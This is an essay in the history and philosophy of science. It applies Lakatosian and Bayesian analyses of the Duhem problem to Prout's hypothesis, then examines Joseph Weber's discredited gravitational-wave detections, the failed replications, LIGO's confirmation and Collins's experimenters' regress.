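Imre Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, points out that Prout's claim and Stas's figure of 35.5 for chlorine contradict each other only if chlorine is assumed to be a pure element. He imagines a chemist who puts a gas through seventeen purifying procedures. The chemist can check that he carried out all seventeen, but his belief that whatever survives them is a pure element is a theory, which he uses without testing it while he tests Prout's. Someone who trusted Prout more than the purification theory could just as logically conclude from the figure that the seventeen procedures were inadequate.

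Blaming the observations is sometimes right. In 1694 Newton told John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, to reinterpret observations that contradicted Newton's theory of the moon, and Flamsteed did. Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, uses the episode to show that a theorist may challenge an experimenter's results. Prout's increase in Davy's density for muriatic acid gas looks similar, but Newton gave Flamsteed a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light, which applied to any observation of the sky, whereas Prout had only a guess that similar methods produce similar errors. Lakatos's own rule is to try replacing each of the conflicting theories in turn and keep the change that yields the most new predictions that come true.

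### Prout's hypothesis as a research programme

Lakatos thought that philosophers should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than one theory at a time. The theories in a programme share a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up. When a prediction fails, they instead change the auxiliary hypotheses around the core, which form its protective belt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he called a programme progressive if each new version predicted something that its predecessor did not and some of those predictions came true, and degenerating otherwise.

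Prout's programme was one of Lakatos's two main examples, and he described it as "progressing in an ocean of anomalies". According to Lakatos, Prout knew that many measured weights did not fit and blamed impure substances. His followers then set out to overthrow the theories of purification behind those weights, and defeated them one after another. Stas tired of the struggle, but Marignac replied that Stas's experiments were exact and that imperfect methods might still explain the remaining differences. Soddy and others in Rutherford's school later stretched the concept of a pure element to allow for isotopes. Lakatos concluded that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate the programme.

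This is reasonable advice about what to pursue, since somebody should have gone on asking why so many atomic weights were nearly whole. But it is weak as history, and Lakatos concedes much of this in a footnote, where he calls his account "rational reconstruction rather than actual history". Prout in fact denied that there were any anomalies and claimed that chlorine's atomic weight was exactly 36. Lakatos also admits that the decisive step was a side-effect of work in a distant programme, and that Prout's followers never thought of building centrifuges to separate elements. He names no theory of purification that they overthrew before Soddy's time.

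The programme also does badly by Lakatos's own test for most of the century. The smaller units that Marignac and Dumas proposed made it predict less. Lakatos says that Crookes's theories of fractionation anticipated no new fact. Better analysis, which he counts as the programme's achievement, made it more certain that chlorine did not fit. He writes that Prout's theory prevailed over Stas's refutation in the end, but Stas's figure still stands, and even single isotopes are not exact multiples of hydrogen.

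Lakatos's account gives a working chemist little guidance either. A degenerating programme can always recover, as the Stanford encyclopedia notes, so we can say at most that it looks unhealthy at present. A chemist in 1860 deciding whether to spend ten more years on Prout's hypothesis would have learned only that nobody was obliged to give up. Lakatos also does not say how strongly she should have believed the hypothesis.

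### Howson and Urbach's calculation

Bayesian philosophers have tried to fill that gap by calculating how much of the blame each assumption should take. The best-known calculation for Prout is in Howson and Urbach's *Scientific reasoning* (2005, first published in 1989). It involves Prout's hypothesis, *t*, and the assumption that the measurements were accurate enough to test it, *a*. Howson and Urbach say that Prout and Thomson were fairly sure of *t* and thought *a* more likely true than false. They therefore give *t* and *a* starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and treat the two as independent. The anomaly is a measured value for chlorine of 35.83, where the hypothesis requires 36.

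Next they need the probability of the anomaly in each case. If *t* and *a* are both true, it is 0, because an accurate measurement would have given 36. If *t* is true and the measurements are poor, it is 0.02. If *t* is false, it is 0.01 whether or not the measurements are good. One way to understand the last two figures is that if atomic weights had nothing to do with whole numbers, each of the hundred two-decimal values between 35 and 36 would be equally likely. A faulty measurement of a true 36 would more often give a value near 36.

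| Prout's hypothesis (*t*) | Measurements accurate (*a*) | Credence before | Probability of the anomaly | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The products add up to 0.0082. The rows in which *t* is true contribute 0.0072, so the new credence in *t* is 0.0072/0.0082, or 0.878. The rows in which *a* is true contribute 0.0006, so the new credence in *a* is 0.073. Credence in Prout's hypothesis has barely fallen, and nearly all the blame goes to the measurements. Howson and Urbach conclude that Prout and Thomson were rational to keep the hypothesis and adjust the figures.

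That inference is stronger than the calculation supports. The anomaly has a probability of 0.008 if *t* is true (0.4 × 0.02) and 0.01 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8, which is close to neutral. Chlorine therefore gave Prout little reason to change his mind, but the calculation does not show that he had good reason to be 0.9 confident in the first place.

Even 0.6 for the measurements is probably too high, given how imprecise the gas densities were. With *a* at 0.3, the likelihood ratio becomes 1.4, and the failed prediction raises *t* to 0.93. A failed prediction can be sound evidence for a hypothesis, though this looks like a mistake. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, describes an experiment by Einstein and de Haas on the theory that tiny circulating currents cause magnetism. The result was wrong by a factor of two, but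 physicists still took it as strong support because rival theories gave no reason to expect anything like it. A value of 35.83 for chlorine is a near miss that could favour the hypothesis in the same way, but the more accurate 35.5 is halfway between two whole numbers.

### An assumption that nobody listed

Howson and Urbach's figures are for the 1810s. The next two calculations are for a chemist of Stas's time, and their figures are illustrative. Neither Howson and Urbach nor any nineteenth-century chemist proposed them.

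Suppose this chemist also starts with *t* at 0.9, but decades of better analysis have raised *a* to 0.99. The case in which Prout is right and the measurements are wrong now has a credence of 0.009, and multiplying by 0.02 gives 0.00018. The cases in which Prout is wrong still give 0.001. The new credence in *t* is 0.00018/0.00118, or about 0.15, while *a* stays high at 0.84. Someone who began as confident as Prout should now think Prout was probably wrong, which is roughly what happened to Stas.

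The result changes if we add a third assumption, that all atoms of a pure element weigh the same, and give it a probability of 0.95. The prediction of a whole number depends on this as much as on accurate measurements. If Prout is right, the anomaly can now arise because either assumption is false, and the probability of at least one being false is 1 − (0.99 × 0.95), or 0.0595. Keeping 0.02 as the probability of the anomaly in those cases, the products are 0.9 × 0.0595 × 0.02 = 0.00107 if *t* is true and 0.001 if it is false. The credence in *t* is back to about 0.52, and the probability that the third assumption is false rises from 0.05 to about 0.46.

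The chemist in the first illustration used his evidence and arithmetic correctly, but he left out the assumption that chlorine's atoms were alike, which amounts to giving it a credence of 1. A chemist who was 95% sure of that assumption would hardly have thought it worth mentioning, but the remaining 5% of doubt is enough to change the hypothesis from probably false to an open question.

Its effect depends on how good the measurements are. In Howson and Urbach's original calculation, adding the same assumption at 0.95 only moves *t* from 0.878 to 0.886, because a 5% doubt hardly matters beside a 40% doubt about the measurements. Stas removed almost all doubt about the measurements, so most of the remaining doubt lay in an assumption he was not examining. More accuracy could not have helped him, because all his methods gave average weights.

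The exact figure of 0.52 should not carry much weight. If chlorine is a mixture, its average could fall anywhere between two whole numbers, so 0.01 may be a fairer probability for that case than 0.02. Then *t* returns only to 0.38 and the doubt about identical atoms rises to 0.31, which is still far from a refutation.

Lakatos explained why such omissions are hard to avoid. The premises behind a prediction cannot all be listed, so any list ends with an implicit "etc.", which may include the false premise. He described the target of a refutation as "shaped while the arrow is already in the air", because critics discover what they were assuming only after the prediction has failed.

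People who did state the assumption could argue for it. In 1871 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell argued that hydrogen could not come in two kinds, because physicists had the means to separate slightly heavier molecules from lighter ones, and no such separation had succeeded. Hydrogen does come in two stable kinds, one about twice as heavy as the other, but the heavy kind is so rare that nobody found it until 1931. So listing the assumption would not have been enough to save a chemist from error, but it would have turned a certainty into a claim whose reasons others could examine.

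### Where the starting credences come from

These calculations depend heavily on the credences that go into them, and nobody measured those of Prout, Thomson or Stas. *The Duhem Problem*, a thesis chapter on the Bayesian approach, objects that assigning beliefs to people long dead requires very strong assumptions. It also argues that 0.9 suits only chemists in England, since those on the Continent were always sceptical, and that Howson and Urbach should have lowered their figure in light of Stas's verdict, which they quote.

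The table shows the effect of changing only the initial credence in Prout's hypothesis. The probabilities of the anomaly are the same as those used above.

| Credence in *t* before | After, with measurements at 0.6 | After, with measurements at 0.99 | After, with the third assumption added at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

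A Continental chemist who gave Prout's hypothesis a starting probability of 0.2 could have allowed for atoms of unequal weight and still have dismissed Prout. He would also have blamed the early measurements much less than Prout did, since *a* would have fallen only from 0.6 to 0.5. Howson and Urbach tried a lower starting figure for *t*, 0.7, and ended with 0.65 for *t* and 0.21 for *a*. Their result is therefore fairly stable for people who already believed Prout, but this doesn't show much about everyone else.

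The thesis chapter adds that the measurements suggesting whole numbers came from much the same techniques as the one for chlorine, so anyone who trusted them as support for the hypothesis should also have counted the chlorine result against it. This seems right insofar as the 0.9 is meant to rest on Prout's gas densities. A chemist could also have reached a high figure because the idea of a single basic matter was attractive, but a reader who did not find it attractive would have had no reason to share that figure.

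Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, objects more generally that these calculations are like homework problems in which the student already knows the answer. Given any historical verdict about what to blame, a Bayesian can find credences that produce it, and exchanging the roles of theory and auxiliary assumption produces the opposite verdict. In Prout's case, if *t* starts at 0.6 and *a* at 0.9, and Howson and Urbach's other numbers are unchanged, *t* falls to 0.23 and *a* only to 0.69. Mayo therefore thinks the Duhem problem comes back as the problem of justifying the credences. She also finds 0.9 too high for almost any theory, since it leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives, including those nobody has thought of yet.

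### What the rival theories predict

Jon Dorling, whose 1979 paper was the model for Howson and Urbach's calculation, had already answered part of this. He used the example of the moon, whose motion appeared to be speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newtonian theory explained the effect, and astronomers celebrated. When John Couch Adams found an error in the calculation, the same observations contradicted the theory, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and blamed the auxiliary assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Dorling gave Newtonian theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6, as Howson and Urbach later did for Prout. After the failed prediction, the theory's probability was 0.897 and the assumption's was 0.003.

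He replies to the charge of invented numbers by saying that they only stand in for rough judgements, and that the important thing is whether the verdict stays the same when they change. In his example it does. If the auxiliary assumption starts at a probability of 0.99, the theory falls to 0.75 and the assumption to 0.165. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.067. Most of the blame falls on the assumption even when it starts out as the more probable of the two.

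On Dorling's analysis, the verdict is stable because most serious rivals to Newton's theory also implied that the moon should not speed up. He estimated that only about 2% of the credence a nineteenth-century astronomer gave to the rivals belonged to ones that would produce the effect without tidal friction and the like, so abandoning Newton would have explained almost nothing. He thinks a theory should lose credence when a rival easily predicts the awkward result. His example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline, since nearly every other economic theory led people to expect a rise. In his 1979 paper he said he meant to attack the habit of shrugging off refutations, which he considered justified only when the theory was much more likely than not and no plausible rival readily explained the anomaly.

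Prout's hypothesis does not meet that condition. On Berzelius's rival view, a fractional value for chlorine was to be expected. Accordingly, Howson and Urbach make the anomaly half as probable on the rivals as on Prout's hypothesis with poor measurements; the corresponding figure in Dorling's example is a fiftieth. This difference is the main reason why raising the probability of the auxiliary assumption to 0.99 lowers the probability of Newton's theory only to 0.75 but that of Prout's hypothesis to 0.15. It is also the main reason why exchanging the starting credences reverses the verdict on Prout but not on Newton. Dorling's defence therefore works for his own example but does little to support Howson and Urbach's.

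Mayo would not be satisfied even in the case of the moon, because the 2% is itself an estimate of what typical scientists believed and covers theories that nobody had yet thought of. She also objects that the anomaly alone should not lower the probability of an assumption to 0.003. Astronomers then had no separate evidence that tidal friction was to blame. They could justifiably say only that they had not ruled it out, and hence that the anomaly did not show Newton to be wrong. To go further, they had to investigate the auxiliary assumption directly, by methods that did not depend on anyone's opinion of Newton.

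This fits what happened with chlorine better than any of the calculations do. Stas ran a direct test of this kind on the accuracy of his measurements when he determined one atomic weight by several routes. Nobody had an adequate test of whether chlorine's atoms were alike until Aston built his mass spectrograph. But Mayo's method also works only on assumptions that someone has thought to question. If chemists had applied it in 1860 to the assumptions they had listed, they would have judged the measurements sound and Prout's hypothesis at fault.

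## Joseph Weber's gravitational waves: a false report of a real phenomenon

Like Stas, Joseph Weber relied on assumptions he could not fully list, though he tested many of them. He had been a radar officer in the US Navy and then a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Maryland. He took up general relativity in the mid-1950s, when physicists were still arguing about whether gravitational waves were real or an artefact of the mathematics. In 1969 he reported that two aluminium bars 1,000 km apart had shaken simultaneously more often than chance would explain, and he inferred that gravitational waves were shaking them. He was right that such waves reach the Earth, but his bars had not detected them.

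### What a gravitational wave does to a bar

A gravitational wave changes the distances between objects. If one passes through a ring of floating objects, the ring stretches in one direction and shrinks at right angles to it, then does the reverse, at the frequency of the wave. Physicists measure a wave's strength by its strain, *h*, a fractional change in length. Two free masses a distance *L* apart change their separation by *hL*/2, so the change grows with the distance (Saulson 1998, *Physics of Gravitational Wave Detection*).

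The ends of a solid bar are not free, because the metal between them acts like a spring. A spring with a mass at each end has a natural frequency, and a wave at that frequency sets the bar vibrating, much as a sound can set a tuning fork humming. The vibration outlasts the wave, dying away over a time of about *Q*/π*f*, where *f* is the natural frequency and *Q* measures how slowly the bar loses energy. Physicists in Moscow reported a *Q* of 100,000 for a bar like Weber's, which at 1,660 Hz gives about 19 seconds, even if the wave lasted a thousandth of a second. The electronics therefore have much longer to pick out the signal from the amplifier's own noise. But the bar responds only near its own frequency, and its vibration reveals little about the wave's shape.

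Weber's main cylinders were 153 cm long and 66 cm across, weighed about 1.4 tonnes and vibrated at about 1,660 Hz. According to *Bars and Measures* (Bartusiak 2000), Weber's student Robert Forward chose the length by spreading his arms to see how big a bar he could handle. Each cylinder hung from a steel wire in a vacuum tank. Crystals glued around the cylinder's middle produced a voltage when squeezed, turning its vibration into an electrical signal.

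Heat limits what such a bar can detect. The atoms of a bar at room temperature jostle constantly, and this keeps its main vibration going with an average energy of *kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. For a bar of mass *M*, the typical movement of its ends is

√(*kT* / ½*M*(2π*f*)²) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres

or about a tenth of the width of a proton. Weber had measured this motion by 1966. Logan, in *Gravitational waves*, a 1973 survey of the field, called the precision unprecedented. Weber's electronics were thus good enough to show the bar trembling with its own heat, and a gravitational wave had to stand out against that trembling.

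### Counting coincidences

With a single bar, Weber could not tell a wave from a random surge of heat. Random surges in two bars are unrelated, so he looked for moments when both bars surged together. After a car ran into the building that housed one of his detectors, he decided they had to be much further apart. He kept one in Maryland and put another at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, with a telephone line between them. If both signals rose past a threshold within 0.44 seconds of each other, he counted a coincidence.

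Some coincidences happen by chance. Weber estimated how many by comparing the two records again with one of them delayed by, say, five seconds. Signals from a disturbance that had struck both bars at once would no longer line up, while chance matches would be as common as before. The average count over many delays is the background, and any excess over it at zero delay needs an explanation.

*New Gravitational Radiation Experiments* (Weber, Lee and colleagues, 1973) shows how this works in a later version of the experiment. The team divided the day into 864,000 intervals of a tenth of a second and set the threshold so that each bar crossed it about 4,000 times a day, or in one interval out of 216. By chance, both bars should cross it in the same interval about 18.5 times a day (864,000/216²). The delayed comparisons gave 392 matches in 20.8 days, or 18.8 a day. With no delay there were 531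 matches, an excess of 139.

Physicists, including those at LIGO, still estimate background this way. But the method removes only accidental matches. A power surge that reached both sites would also produce an excess at zero delay, so Weber looked for links with earthquakes, solar flares, lightning, cosmic rays and network television, and found none. Until 1973, the Argonne signal was also sent by telephone line to be recorded in the same room as the Maryland signal, where a single electrical disturbance could have affected both recordings. His group then tried separate recorders, and the excess remained.

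The method also does not correct for an analyst who adjusts the threshold after seeing the results. If he keeps whichever setting gives the most matches at zero delay, he will produce an excess even when there is no signal.

### The claims of 1969 and 1970

Weber announced his detection at a relativity conference in Cincinnati in June 1969, to applause. According to Physics Today's *Weber Reports 1660-Hz Gravitational Waves from Outer Space* (1969), in 81 days he had recorded 17 significant coincidences between two detectors, five among three and three among four. On 20 March he had recorded a pair of three-detector coincidences that he calculated should happen by chance once in 70 million years. He had expected two or three gravitational waves a year and was finding roughly one a week.

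Logan reports that Weber's statistical argument contained a very serious error, but that a correct version still left more coincidences than chance would produce. Many physicists therefore believed him. The following year, according to the American Physical Society's *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*, Weber claimed 311 coincidences in seven months.

His 1970 paper also reported a daily pattern. A bar responds best to a wave that arrives side-on, and Weber's bars lay east to west, so they were most sensitive to a source when it crossed the north–south line of the sky. Astronomers time such crossings by sidereal time, which follows the stars and gains a day on ordinary time each year. Over seven months, a source among the stars drifts more than halfway round an ordinary clock, while disturbances from traffic or factories keep to ordinary time. Weber's data for May to December 1969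 showed no pattern by ordinary time. By sidereal time they peaked at about 18 hours and 6 hours, close to 17:43 and 5:43, when his bars were best placed to receive waves from the centre of the Galaxy. He put the departure from an even spread at more than six standard deviations.

This was impressive, because it is hard to think of anything on Earth that keeps sidereal time. It also had to be a pattern with two peaks a day. Gravitational waves pass through the Earth almost undiminished, and a bar responds equally to waves from above and below. If θ is the angle between the bar and the direction of the source, the energy the bar absorbs varies as sin⁴θ. For a bar lying east to west,

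cos θ = cos δ sin *H*

where δ is the source's angle north or south of the celestial equator and *H* measures how far the Earth has turned since the source last crossed the north–south line. Half a turn later sin *H* has changed sign, but sin⁴θ is the same. The response therefore has to repeat every 12 hours. For the centre of the Galaxy, 29° south of the equator, it falls to about a twentieth of its maximum between the peaks.

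Weber had earlier reported data for February to July 1969 with a peak near 17:43 and a low point near 5:43, a 24-hour pattern that a steady source of gravitational waves could not produce. Bartusiak writes that when Weber described a 24-hour cycle in a 1970 lecture, someone in the audience pointed out the problem. Weber was soon reporting peaks every 12 hours. He said that his group had been folding the second half of each day onto the first to get better statistics, and that this had led him to misstate the result. That might explain a slip in a lecture but not the earlier data, because folded data cannot show a difference between the two halves of the day. According to Logan, Weber then published only folded results from the later runs, so readers could not check whether both peaks were there. Three Soviet physicists who analysed a summary of other 1969 data from Weber concluded that it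 did not confirm a source at the galactic centre.

### Too many bursts

If the waves came from the galactic centre, about 30,000 light years away, the bursts had to be enormous to shake a bar on Earth. Weber estimated that the source was converting about 1,000 solar masses into gravitational waves every year. Other estimates reached 10,000 or more. The astrophysicists Dennis Sciama, George Field and Martin Rees argued that a steady loss of more than about 70 solar masses a year would have had visible effects on the Galaxy, which nobody had seen. Levine and Garwin (1975), in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector*, calculated that Weber's rate would use up much of the Galaxy's mass in 100 million years, but the Galaxy is about 10 billion years old.

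The discrepancy of a factor of 1,000 often mentioned in accounts of the case is in the number of bursts, not their strength. William Press and Kip Thorne wrote in a 1972 review that each burst looked roughly as one would expect from a strong supernova or a collapsing star somewhere in the Galaxy, but that there were at least 1,000 times too many bursts. Stephen Hawking and Gary Gibbons similarly argued that if newly formed neutron stars were producing the bursts, they had to be within about 300 light years of the Earth, and there were far too few of them to produce one burst a day.

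This was a good reason to start with a low credence in Weber's result, but it did not refute it. The source might have been nearer than the galactic centre, or temporary, or emitting its waves in a beam that happened to point at us, though nobody had a satisfactory model of such a source. Astronomers had been surprised before, in the early 1930s, when a radio engineer, Karl Jansky, correctly traced a steady hiss in his receiver to the direction of the galactic centre. Press and Thorne left open the possibility that Weber had found something entirely new.

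### Other people's bars

By 1972 about a dozen groups had built detectors or were building them. These are the results that bore most directly on Weber's claim:

| Group | Detector | Frequency | Running time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow (Braginskii) | two bars of 1.3 tonnes | 1,640 Hz | 20 days | no events |
| IBM (Levine and Garwin) | one bar, 120 kg | 1,695 Hz | 18 days | no events |
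| IBM, second bar | one bar, 480 kg | 1,637 Hz | 27 days, December 1973 | one pulse above the noise |
| Bell Labs (Tyson) | one bar, 3.6 tonnes | 710 Hz | three months | no events |
| Glasgow (Drever) | two split bars | a broad band | seven months | no signal |
| Munich and Frascati | two close copies of Weber's bars | 1,661 Hz | 150 days, July 1973 to May 1974 | no excess |

The Glasgow detectors were bars cut in half, with the crystal sandwiched between the halves. This made them less sensitive to long pulses but better at timing short ones. In an early run Drever recorded one event that shook both detectors at once and met his criteria, but no other group had a detector running at that moment to check it.

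Weber objected that none of the early experiments had repeated his own. He said that the IBM bar was too light and that Tyson was searching at the wrong frequency. Both groups had only one detector, whereas his signals were small and showed up only when two detectors were compared.

Some of these objections had answers from the start. Weber had run a disc-shaped detector at 1,030 Hz and found at least as many events as at 1,660 Hz. This implied that the waves covered a wide range of frequencies, so Tyson was less likely to miss them at 710 Hz. One detector is also enough for a negative result. "But if you see nothing, then there's nothing there," James Levine of IBM told Physics Today (*No gravity-wave confirmation by the new experiments*). A second detector is needed when there is a signal, to rule out lorries and earthquakes as its cause. The IBM group had also tested whether it could detect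 a signal by giving its second bar 100 artificial knocks, and the analysis picked up 98.

The objection about small signals was better. Levine conceded that his first bar might have missed pulses that were weak but very frequent. Weber's group had estimated that it would catch 20% of pulses with energy *kT* and 1% of those with energy *kT*/60. If the pulses had energy *kT*/60, seven detections a day meant that about 700 were arriving. Pulses that weak would have escaped the single bars at IBM and Bell Labs, but their number made the problem of too many bursts 100 times worse, and their total energy was only about two thirds lower than if each had energy *kT*.

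The Munich and Frascati groups answered the objection by using two detectors of Weber's mass and design. In 1974 Weber was still citing them as the only other team that had seen a significant number of coincidences, but the team disagreed. Its final paper, in 1978, reported that the data did not give "the slightest hint" of a common influence on the two bars (quoted in Franklin 2010, *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*). The team had analysed the data both by its own method and by an approximation of the one Weber preferred. Tyson's Bell Labs bar later ran with a twin at the University of Rochester for about 440 days between 1979 and 1981, also without detecting a signal.

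Tyson had also noticed in 1973 that Weber's events were still right at the level of the noise, even though Weber had made his detectors at least ten times more sensitive since 1969. Real pulses strong enough to detect in 1969 should have been well above the noise by 1973. An effect that shrinks as the instrument improves usually comes from the instrument or the analysis.

### What went wrong in the analysis

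In his early work, Weber found coincidences by eye, scanning pen traces on paper charts. Saulson (2014), in *Joe Weber and the “original sin” of gravitational wave detection*, points out that this left obvious room for bias, because the person deciding whether a wiggle counted could see whether the other trace had one too. According to the American Physical Society's account, Weber also did not define his threshold consistently or precisely.

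Levine showed how large a false signal a movable threshold can produce. He generated two streams of random numbers, cut them into 40 segments, and tried three thresholds for each stream, which gave nine combinations per segment. For each segment he kept the combination with the most coincidences at zero delay. The total was 258 above a background of 1,811, with a standard deviation of 42, so pure noise had produced a six-standard-deviation signal. Choosing the best combination added only about one standard deviation per segment, but the 40 gains were all in the same direction and added up in full, while the random errors partly cancelled.

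Nobody has shown that Weber did exactly this, and Levine's example was deliberately extreme. Weber later published results at a range of thresholds to show that the effect did not depend on which one he chose. He had also stopped processing the data himself in 1972 to avoid bias. But his group's 1973 paper states that it had not found coincidences on every tape or with every reasonable computer program. The group blamed each failure on extra noise in a detector or on the program. An analyst who looks for faults only when the signal is missing will end up keeping the tapes that show a signal by chance.

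Switching to a computer introduced a different error. David Douglass of Rochester found it in 1973, and Richard Garwin of IBM described it in a letter printed in Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. The data came in records of 1,000 intervals. When one bar crossed its threshold in the first or last interval of a record, the program matched that crossing with the other bar's next one, whenever it came, and counted a coincidence. Douglass examined a four-day tape and found that the error had created nearly all of its "real" coincidences.

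The published figures support him. Each day has 864 records and so 1,728 first or last intervals. At one crossing per 216 intervals, the program should have produced 1,728/216, or eight, false coincidences a day, close to the excess of about seven that Weber's group had reported. The delayed comparisons matched pure chance almost exactly, so the false coincidences seem to have arisen only at zero delay, which made them look like a signal. According to Weber's paper, the group had searched for spurious signals at the beginning or end of a block of data and found none.

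Weber acknowledged the mistake and corrected it within a week of hearing about it. But he maintained that the corrected tape still gave eight events a day. In a 1975 letter to Physics Today, he put the tape's excess at 5.7 standard deviations after three independent scientists had checked the computing. The Munich group also found a peak near zero delay, though a much weaker one, on a four-day tape that Weber had sent, and could not explain it. The programming error therefore discredits the published result but does not explain everything Weber saw.

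Garwin's second argument did not depend on the error in the program. Weber's excess coincidences were confined to a single interval of a tenth of a second, but his electronics included a filter that passed a band only 1.6 Hz wide, which blurs the timing of any signal. When Levine simulated the apparatus, coincidences from real pulses spread over several intervals. Garwin therefore argued that gravitational waves could not have produced the narrow peak.

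The most embarrassing error came to light in June 1974 at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Weber had reported an excess of 2.6 standard deviations in coincidences between one of his bars in Maryland and Douglass's bar in Rochester. But one laboratory had recorded its times in Eastern Daylight Time and the other in Greenwich Mean Time, and Weber's group had assumed the times matched. The coincidences were therefore between vibrations four hours apart, and gravitational waves could not have caused them because a wave would reach both bars almost simultaneously.

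This was in effect an unplanned blind test, and it showed that Weber's procedure could find a signal in records that could not contain one. Weber replied that he had never published those results as a positive detection, and that on review, with all the corrections made, the excess was larger than he had first reported. That didn't help him much. If a method finds coincidences both when the records are aligned and when they are four hours out of step, the coincidences are little evidence of anything. In the terms used earlier, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

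By 1975 nearly every other physicist in the field had rejected Weber's results, but he defended them until he died in 2000. He also later made an equally disputed claim about detecting neutrinos. Saulson notes that none of the many technical explanations proposed for the false coincidences has been widely accepted.

### LIGO's signal

On 14 September 2015 the two LIGO observatories, in Louisiana and Washington state, recorded a gravitational wave. By the Jewish calendar it was the fifteenth anniversary of Weber's death, as his widow, the astronomer Virginia Trimble, notes. Each observatory sends laser light down two 4 km arms set at right angles and compares the light that comes back. A passing wave lengthens one arm while it shortens the other. LIGO announced the detection on 11 February 2016.

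The signal's peak strain was 1.0 × 10⁻²¹. It stayed in LIGO's range for about 0.2 seconds, while its frequency rose from 35 to 250 Hz. It came from two black holes that merged about 1.3 billion light years away, turning about three solar masses into gravitational waves.

Weber's bars could not have registered LIGO's signal. *The Search for Gravitational Waves* puts the sensitivity of his design at a strain of about 10⁻¹⁶ for millisecond pulses, which is 100,000 times larger than the signal. The wave also faded long before its frequency could reach the 1,660 Hz to which the bars were tuned. If the same two black holes had merged at the centre of our own Galaxy, 30,000 light years away, the strain would have been about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, because strain is inversely proportional to distance. That would still have been too weak for Weber's bars, even at the right frequency.

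Most of LIGO's advantage comes from its length. A bar works best when sound crosses it in about one period of the wave, which limits a 1,660 Hz bar to about a metre and a half. Saulson explains that the best length for free masses depends instead on the speed of light, which is about 100,000 times the speed of sound in metal, so the movement to be measured can be larger by the same factor. Weber had considered free masses in his 1961 book but decided that in practice a detector needed masses joined together. Robert Forward, who had built Weber's first bar, later built one of the earliest laser detectors with free masses.

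Later results have not supported Weber's claims. *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) notes that laser detectors far more sensitive than any bar detector have never seen events of the size he claimed. In 2025, LIGO and its partners, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan, published a catalogue of 218 candidate signals, all from pairs of black holes or neutron stars merging in other galaxies. The strongest signal they reported that year, detected on 14 January, was more than three times as far above the noise as the first one detected. Physicists used it to test Hawking's theorem that the total surface area of black holes cannot shrink when they merge.

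### What Weber got right

Later physicists confirmed that gravitational waves exist and reach the Earth, but not Weber's more specific claims about the strength of the bursts, how often they arrived, or their source at the galactic centre. What they confirmed was hardly Weber's idea, since it came from Einstein's theory. His distinctive belief was that somebody could build an instrument to detect the waves. According to Bartusiak, his colleagues expected this to take a century when he began. It took 55 years from his first detailed proposal in 1960, so on that point he was closer to the truth than they were.

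Most of Weber's critics already accepted that gravitational waves exist. Inside Science's *The Man Who Might Have Won a Nobel Prize* (2017) describes other physicists as doubting his detection and not the waves themselves, though a few sceptics about the waves remained. Garwin's letter disputed only the evidence, saying that Weber's team had offered "no credible evidence at all" that it had detected anything. Some physicists who had tried and failed to reproduce Weber's results kept looking for gravitational waves by other means, including Ronald Drever of the Glasgow group and Rainer Weiss of MIT, who became two of LIGO's founders.

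Weber's coincidences did nothing to establish that gravitational waves exist. Anyone who had become more confident in the waves because of his 1969 paper should by 1975 have returned to about the level of confidence they had from general relativity alone. Prout's evidence held up better, because more accurate atomic weights still showed a real pattern of near-whole numbers that needed explaining, while Weber's signal disappeared when other people built better detectors.

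Weber's mistaken report led others to work on the question. *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors (2010)* credits the 1969 results with prompting about ten groups to try to repeat them. Tyson, who spent years failing to find Weber's waves, wrote with a colleague in 1978 that none of the research then under way would have been happening without Weber's pioneering experiments. Some of the credit belongs to the detector, whose design Weber had published nearly a decade before he claimed a detection. But the claim filled conference rooms and brought in people from other fields, including Tyson, whom Bell Labs had hired to work on low-temperature physics. The bars they built never made a confirmed detection, and the last bar projects had stopped taking data by 2016.

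## Whether physicists had good grounds to reject Weber

By 1975 nearly every physicist who worked on gravitational waves had decided that Weber had not detected any. The British sociologist Harry Collins, who had been interviewing them since 1972, concluded that their experiments had not forced them to decide this. Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics at the University of Colorado, thinks they had ample evidence for their decision.

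### The experimenters' regress

Collins first made his argument in 1975 and later named it the experimenters' regress. As Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, restates it, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Experimenting is a skill that nobody can fully write down, so a physicist who copies a detector from its published description may build one that doesn't work.
2. If a second detector finds nothing, either there is nothing to find or the second detector is bad.
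3. The only reliable sign of a good detector is that it gives the right result.
4. When physicists disagree about whether the waves are there, they disagree about what the right result is.

Repeating an experiment cannot by itself settle whether a disputed phenomenon exists, because each side can say the other's detector is bad and neither can prove its own is good without assuming the answer.

Most experiments escape the regress because everyone agrees on what success looks like. Collins had also studied a physicist named Harrison, who had great trouble building two lasers although he knew the type well. Nobody doubted that such a laser could work, and a working one could vaporise concrete. Physicists had no comparable agreed test of whether Weber's bars worked.

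Collins's evidence that physicists relied on something other than experiment comes from his interviews. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, lists the non-scientific reasons they gave for trusting or distrusting a group, including an experimenter's personality, nationality and past failures, the prestige of his university, and whether he worked in industry. One physicist admitted that he could not examine the experiment under discussion as carefully as he would have liked. Weber criticised all six experiments that had failed to confirm his, and other physicists, including critics of Weber, found fault with five of them.

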